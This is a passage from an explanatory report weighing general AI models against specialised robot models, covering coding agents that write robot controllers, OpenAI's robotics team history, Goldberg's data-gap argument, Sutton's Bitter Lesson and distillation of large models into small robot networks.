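Here $u - u_0$ is how many pixels the point lies to the right of the picture's centre, $Z$ is its distance in front of the camera, $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, and $X$ is how far to the right the object is in metres. With a focal length of 600 pixels, an object that appears 150 pixels to the right and is 0.8 metres away lies 0.2 metres to the right. A model that estimates this directly from the image can easily be several centimetres out, which is enough to miss a cup. The formula gives the right position only if the depth is correct. If the estimated distance is 1 metre instead of 0.8, the result is 0.25 metres and the gripper will still miss.

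Wang and colleagues found little benefit when Astra built a library of its own operations. With the library, its score fell from 38.0 to 37.0 and its success rate from 31.0% to 26.3%. Robocurve found a large benefit on real robot arms in November 2026. Its mean score, which gives partial credit, rose from 66% with a plain harness to 97% when the model wrote its own tools. The quality of the tools may explain part of the difference. Ge and colleagues accepted a tool only after it had passed a test, and good tools also worked for other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 2 of 25 attempts with single positions and 12 of 25 with tools that Claude models had written.

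Separating the effects of the harness and the model requires varying both on the same tasks. Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, using two real robot arms and ten tasks, each attempted three times. Their harness outlines the objects that the model names and uses depth cameras to measure where they are. It has no ready-made grasps.

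| Model | Harness | Successes in 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Pikus and colleagues' | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Robocurve's | 11 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model | Pikus and colleagues' | 5 |
| ZAP, the same small model after training in simulation | Pikus and colleagues' | 29 |

Astra succeeded 18 fewer times with the worse harness, and a weaker model in the better harness succeeded 24 fewer times than Astra. Good performance depended on both the model and the harness, so it makes little sense to divide the credit into percentages. Even a strong model needs the locations of objects, and a small model that has them may still be unable to work out how to pick the objects up.

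ZAP also shows that specialisation can save time and money. Its average task took 146 seconds and cost 29 cents, whereas Astra's took 397 seconds and cost $4.87. ZAP had learned its movements from 40 simple simulated tasks, without recordings of real robots or a larger model to imitate.

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the harness in July. In *Claude plays robotics*, they tested language models on several simulated bodies and found that scores depended as much on the body and the control method as on the model. When they gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that reported the object and distance at any point in the camera image, its success rate on ten tasks with an arm rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects barely helped, although estimated depth helped Astra in Wang's tests. The two sets of tests used different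 models, and an aid that helps one model may not help another.

The combined score also depended on the model, rising from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview with the same bodies and control methods. On simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, much of the progress before Mythos came from later attempts. Older and newer models' first attempts were about equally good, but the newer models learned more from seeing what had gone wrong. Learning from failed attempts is close to debugging, which is probably the best reason to think that skill in software carries over to robotics. But Berman and colleagues didn't test whether the same models' debugging had improved by a similar amount.

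### What someone has to build first

Nearly all these programs call software that other people wrote. The most common example is inverse kinematics, which also converted Astra's gripper positions into joint angles. For a flat arm with two segments of lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$, the elbow has to bend by an angle $\theta$ such that

$$\cos\theta = \frac{d^2 - l_1^2 - l_2^2}{2\,l_1 l_2}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the shoulder to the hand. If both segments are 30 centimetres long and the hand should be 30 centimetres from the shoulder, the cosine is −0.5 and the elbow bends by 120 degrees. For another arm, only the lengths change. Real arms have six or seven joints and need longer calculations, but free software libraries do them for any arm whose dimensions are known.

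Human programmers also rely on libraries they didn't write, so this reliance shouldn't count against the coding agent. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same case for general agents, arguing that general vision-language models already have many of the abilities that robot models acquire through special training, and that traditional tools such as inverse kinematics can supply others.

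Balancing is harder because a two-legged robot has to correct its posture continually, and the right correction depends on its weight, its motors and the floor. Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling their legged robots in real time would take about 83 commands a second, while language models managed fewer than one every two seconds. Writing a controller avoids that delay, and several models wrote Python programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. But when the robot could start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand, and no model got the simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

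Berman and colleagues also let the models train a controller instead of writing one, giving them four hours with a graphics processor and letting them design the rewards and the network. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the most competent controllers, but the humanoid still didn't stand. For walking, coding agents therefore depend on controllers that specialists have already trained. A system that uses one of these controllers does not satisfy the strongest of the four claims. If a coding agent trained such a controller itself, the system would still not satisfy that claim, but it would no longer need a separate robotics team to build the controller.

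Holding things presents a similar problem on a smaller scale. A program can move a gripper to an exact point, but someone or something still has to choose the point. Before training, the small model in Pikus's study planned the right objects and destinations in 95% of simulated scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. It specified impossible positions, closed the gripper above the object or moved an empty gripper across the table. Training on movement raised the share of correct commands to 85% and left the plans almost unchanged. For that model at least, planning and movement were separate skills, and better planning would not have fixed the movement errors.

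Larger models have a milder form of the same weakness. Artificial Analysis also saw grasping failures in its test with a simulated humanoid. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes a simulated contest between Opus 5.5, Astra and two other general models. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. It succeeded when instructed to hold the handles. All four models did better than specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but a specialised policy called Paimon beat them at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

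The failure with the pot is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a single engine, because one sentence fixed it. A language model can read the kind of knowledge that was missing, and an agent could store it in a tool and reuse it. No one has yet made a humanoid stand up in the same way.

General training may eventually supply more of what is missing. Anthropic says Claude's progress at operating robot dogs came from "much more general scaling" rather than a concerted effort to improve its robotics. That is the company's own account, and it doesn't show whether training on code was responsible. Claude still struggled to nudge a beach ball back to its starting place, which people managed after some practice steering the robot by hand. Whoever writes a program for this task would have to predict how the ball might roll off course.

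## OpenAI's robotics team and the case for specialised models

Anthropic credited general training with Claude's progress in robotics, and OpenAI has reorganised its staff around a similar idea. In November 2026, OpenAI dissolved its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. This was the third time since 2020 that it had changed course on whether robotics needs its own team.

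### A hand trained for 13,000 simulated years

OpenAI's first robotics team became known for a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) explain in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that handling the cube was harder than solving the puzzle. A standard program worked out which faces to turn, while a neural network had to make the turns with five fingers, sending commands to 20 joints at 12.5 hertz, without dropping the cube.

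The team trained this network entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and those that earn reward are strengthened. It accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. The team used the same training software as OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, which gives some support to the idea that software and robotics systems can share a design.

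No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so the team trained the network in many slightly different simulations, hoping that it would learn to adjust to the real hand too. A procedure called automatic domain randomisation decided how much to vary each property. For friction, with invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Friction starts with a fixed value of 1.
2. The procedure tests the network at the edge of the current range, while other properties, such as gravity and the size of the cube, vary within theirs.
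3. If the network does well enough, the range grows, perhaps to between 1 and 1.05. If it does badly, the range shrinks.
4. The procedure moves on to another property, and training continues with the new ranges.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the benefit on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to up to 50 target positions in a row. A network trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7 targets on the real hand. After the same training time, one trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3, and the longest-trained network averaged 32. Each average comes from only ten attempts.

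For the cube, the team tested the best network ten times on the same 43-step sequence, with 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube.

| How the system tracked the cube's faces | At least half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

A 20% success rate is low for a product, but it was remarkable for a robotic hand controlled by a network trained without a real cube.

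### Closed for want of data

OpenAI closed the team in 2020. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who had worked on the hand, revealed this on a podcast the following year. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, he said that OpenAI made huge progress wherever it had data, and that a lack of it "was holding us back in terms of robotics". *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) quotes him as saying that the team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself.

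OpenAI's robotics team ran short of data even after 13,000 years of simulated practice, because all of it was with one object. The engineers had built a simulated cube from 26 pieces and bevelled the pieces' edges until it turned like a real one. They would have had to build another model for a towel or a jar of jam. Text, by contrast, already covered almost every subject, and OpenAI concentrated on the language models that led to ChatGPT.

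OpenAI returned to robotics in 2024. The new team was about two months old in May 2024, according to a Forbes report quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024), although The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates the rebuilding to January 2025. OpenAI first planned to supply models to robot makers such as Figure, but Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 to develop its own models.

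OpenAI then began producing its own robot data. 凤凰网's *OpenAI撤销独立机器人团队，将机器人研究并入通用模型体系以加快研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a San Francisco laboratory where about 100 people worked in three shifts, guiding robot arms by remote control through tasks such as folding clothes and putting bread in a toaster. By September 2026 the company was advertising 27 robotics jobs, some with base salaries of up to $500,000.

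The laboratory had given OpenAI plenty of robot recordings before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the unanswered question about the model's training data is serious.

### Did ability or cost decide it?

Two months after that hiring drive, OpenAI no longer had a separate robotics team. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Fortune, 13 November) that the researchers now worked under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff had joined the Applied organisation under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

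OpenAI told Shao that the change would speed up its work on robots. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on Sora, its video generator, because a model that makes realistic videos must capture something about how objects move. Then Astra and other general models proved able to control robots directly. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an early sign of this. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five tries it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

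Shao also gives reasons to suspect that money played a part. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to abandon "side quests", and the company had dropped Sora. Dropping Sora would by itself have disrupted a robotics plan based on it, whatever Astra could do.

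Cost doesn't fully explain the reorganisation, however. OpenAI kept its hardware staff, still plans to demonstrate a humanoid in 2027, and was still advertising robotics jobs the day after Shao's report. The two explanations could both be true, because a capable general model makes a separate research team look like an avoidable expense. The reorganisation shows that OpenAI is betting on a general model, but the company hasn't published an experiment comparing that approach with specialised models, so its decision is weak evidence that the bet is right.

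### The 100,000-year data gap

Many roboticists still think that robots need their own models, and their main argument is about data. In 2025 Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described a "100,000-year data gap" between language models and robots. The figure is roughly how long a person would take to read a large language model's training text. The biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*. With 20 trillion tokens, three words for every four tokens and 240 words a minute, a person who never stopped reading would need

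$$\frac{20 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{240 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 119{,}000 \text{ years}$$

If 100 people each recorded robot movements for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would collect about 23 years of data each year. Goldberg therefore wants engineers to start with established methods, such as explicit models of geometry and physics, and build robots that are useful enough to sell. Those robots can then collect data while they work. He co-founded a company that makes package-sorting robots, so he has an interest in this approach.

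The estimate compares very different kinds of data. A reader takes in about five tokens a second, while two robot arms running at 50 hertz can use 800 numbers a second, plus camera images. Most of those numbers barely differ from the ones before them, so an hour of robot data isn't worth 150 hours of reading, but nobody knows how many hours of reading it is worth. Also, a robot model that starts from a language model doesn't have to relearn everything in the text.

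Money may also be less of an obstacle than the figure suggests. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the November 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, describes Maniformer, a Chinese company founded that February that has already collected more than a million hours (114 years) of data. Maniformer pays people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with hand-held grippers. At that rate, 119,000 years of data would cost about $12.5 billion in wages, slightly more than OpenAI's reported loss for one quarter.

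Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, would object that recordings from hand-held grippers are not robot data. In a 2025 essay he compared such substitutes to sporks, which do the work of neither a spoon nor a fork very well. His argument applies equally to simulations and videos of people:

1. A substitute helps only where it matches what the robot will see and be able to do.
2. A more capable model is better at telling the substitute from the real thing, so it may learn a separate behaviour for each.
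3. Engineers can hide the differences, for instance by editing human hands out of videos, but this also removes information that the model could have used.
4. Robots therefore need a large amount of real robot data, and substitutes can only add to it.

The Rubik's cube project illustrates the first step. When the team trained its vision network without varying the simulated images, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With varied images, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. The second result also partly answers Levine, because it shows that engineers can sometimes make a substitute work by adding variety instead of hiding information.

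A more general reply is that broad training reduces how much data each new task needs. NVIDIA tested its robot model GR00T 2 on 50 tasks it hadn't been trained to do on the robot being used, and it succeeded 40% of the time. According to 凤凰网, five demonstrations per task, less than three minutes of robot data, raised this to 95%. But NVIDIA built GR00T 2 for robots, so the result isn't evidence that training on text and code would also reduce the data needed.

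### Servers and factory floors

Even a general model that can do the job may be the wrong one to run on a robot. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI apparently sees robotics as one more application of general intelligence, like legal or coding tools, and "no longer a special problem". According to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), he still expects small specialised models to have a role because large language models are slow and run on remote servers, so a robot that uses one needs a constant connection.

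Speed and cost are further objections. In NVIDIA's Astranomy study, Astra averaged 18.56 seconds per decision when it controlled a simulated robot directly. The more successful version, which worked in a persistent coding session, cost an estimated $36.40 in computation per success. Better chips and cheaper models will probably reduce both figures and weaken these objections.

Russ Tedrake's argument may hold up for longer. Tedrake, a professor at MIT who also runs the start-up Walden Robotics, says that robotics companies, unlike the AI laboratories, already have robots at work in places such as factories. The data from those robots helps the companies adapt to each job. *Data centers to factory floors* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Walden's own factory robots keep learning after installation and ask for help when they need it.

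Factory data matters because robots must be much more reliable in industry than in a demonstration. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* notes that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. In November, Google DeepMind reported that Apollo 2 humanoids had sorted parts in Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. A robot that sorted one part a minute at that rate would make more than two mistakes an hour.

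Tedrake's advantage could disappear, because AI laboratories can put robots in factories too, as Google did at Mercedes. There, a reasoning model followed the production process, a model trained on robot movements controlled the arms and hands, and Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon helped to build simulations and analyse failures. Pete Florence, co-founder of Generalist, a start-up that trains general models for robots, says it isn't clear that any current model will dominate robotics in the long run. Both he and Tedrake compete with the laboratories, but the evidence so far supports Florence's caution.

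### Many services instead of one engine

Some arguments for specialisation don't depend on current speeds or prices. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of systems, each with a limited job. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. In outline:

1. People produce AI systems through research and development, which consists of tasks such as gathering data, designing a model and testing it.
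2. Specialised systems can learn to do each of these tasks.
3. Together, they could develop a new service for almost any job, such as loading one kind of dishwasher.
4. The collection would then be as general as a single all-purpose agent, although no system in it would be one.

The coding agents that build a robot controller for one task at a time come fairly close to this. But a system that can develop controllers for any robot and any kitchen has to know a lot about software, robots and kitchens, so it starts to look like the general engine it was supposed to make unnecessary.

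Drexler could accept that. He was mainly arguing against the assumption that advanced AI must be a single agent pursuing its own broad goals, and many services with limited tasks could share the same weights. His argument is stronger on how to organise AI systems than on how many networks they need.

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues more directly oppose a single model for everything. Besides their argument about competition for a network's capacity, their 2026 paper proposes a new aim for the field, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. They define it as intelligence that can learn to outperform people at any important task people do, and can also do tasks people lack the skill for. They judge a system by how quickly it learns a new job rather than by how many jobs it can already do.

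By this standard, GR00T 2's improvement after five demonstrations is more impressive than its 40% without any. One general model could still be the starting point for many specialists in both software and robotics, as long as each copy adapted quickly to its own job.

### The Bitter Lesson and its limits

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for general methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat programs based on how experts understand the game. He saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge usually helped at first but later held back progress.

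General models' recent results with robots look like another example. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which succeeded in 64.9% of attempts on the RoboDojo tasks in the company's own tests. With the same harness, the previous version succeeded in 27.6% and Astra in 29.8%. Anthropic also showed Claude solving a Rubik's cube with robot arms, though that is a different task from turning the cube within one hand. ChinaTalk reports that speakers and students at the robot learning conference, which also opened on 9 November, joked darkly that Astra would put them out of work.

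But Sutton's lesson is about methods, and a specialised robot model can use a general method too. OpenAI trained its robot hand with reinforcement learning, and VLAs learn from examples much as language models do. The lesson therefore supports shared design much more than shared weights. Engineers can follow it by training a network to grasp cups instead of writing grasping rules by hand, without also training that network to repair programs.

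The lesson also assumes that the scarce resource is computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. But an hour of real robot data still takes a robot an hour to collect. With enough computing power, a model can practise in simulation instead, but somebody has to build the simulation, as OpenAI's team did for the cube. Rodney Brooks made a related objection in *A Better Lesson*, his reply to Sutton, arguing that human ingenuity had moved into designing networks and preparing data.

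Sutton's own views only partly support OpenAI. In a 2025 interview, he doubted that large language models were a good example of his lesson, because they depend so heavily on human-written text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, robotics should still use a general method, but a language model trained mostly on human text may be the wrong place to start.

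### A large teacher and a small student

Distillation offers a way to combine a general model's ability with a specialist's speed. Engineers use a trained network, the teacher, to train another, the student, which is usually much smaller. The student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible output. A common measure of the difference between them is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

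where $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for option $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives 70% to moving a gripper left, 25% to keeping it still and 5% to moving it right, while the student gives 50%, 30% and 20%. Then $D$ is about 0.12. If training brings the student to 68%, 26% and 6%, $D$ falls to about 0.001. The student learns more from these numbers than from the single instruction "left", because they also show that staying still would be a reasonable second choice.

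Akkaya and colleagues used a form of distillation whenever they redesigned the hand's network. The new network controlled the simulated hand while learning to match the old one's actions, so they didn't lose months of training. Both networks did the same job, whereas a general model used as the teacher could also write software.

Engineers could let a model like Astra work slowly in a simulation that pauses for each decision, then record its successful attempts and train a small network to produce the same movements from the same camera images. At the Astranomy study's price, 1,000 successes would cost $36,400, less than a tenth of the highest salary OpenAI advertised for a roboticist. The small network could run on the robot's own computer instead of a server.

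The student would also copy the teacher's weaknesses. For instance, if it imitated Astra's many small corrections on precision tasks, it would be slow too. It would probably need further practice by trial and error. General models can also learn from specialists, as Gato and π0.7 did in part.

If robots end up running small networks distilled from larger models, advocates of specialisation will have been right about what should control a robot from moment to moment. The small network won't be able to repair a program, so only the larger model could be an example of the same weights working in both fields, and it will be one if it handled both software and the robot's task, even slowly. In that case, advocates of a single engine will have been right about where the skill came from, at least if the small network needed little other robot data.

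To measure how much the teacher contributed, laboratories could train one student on the general model's successes and an identical one on the same number of human demonstrations, then compare the two on unfamiliar objects. They could also count how often a robot at work has to call the general model for help. If it calls for every new cup rather than once a month, it still depends on the general model and not just on its specialised one.
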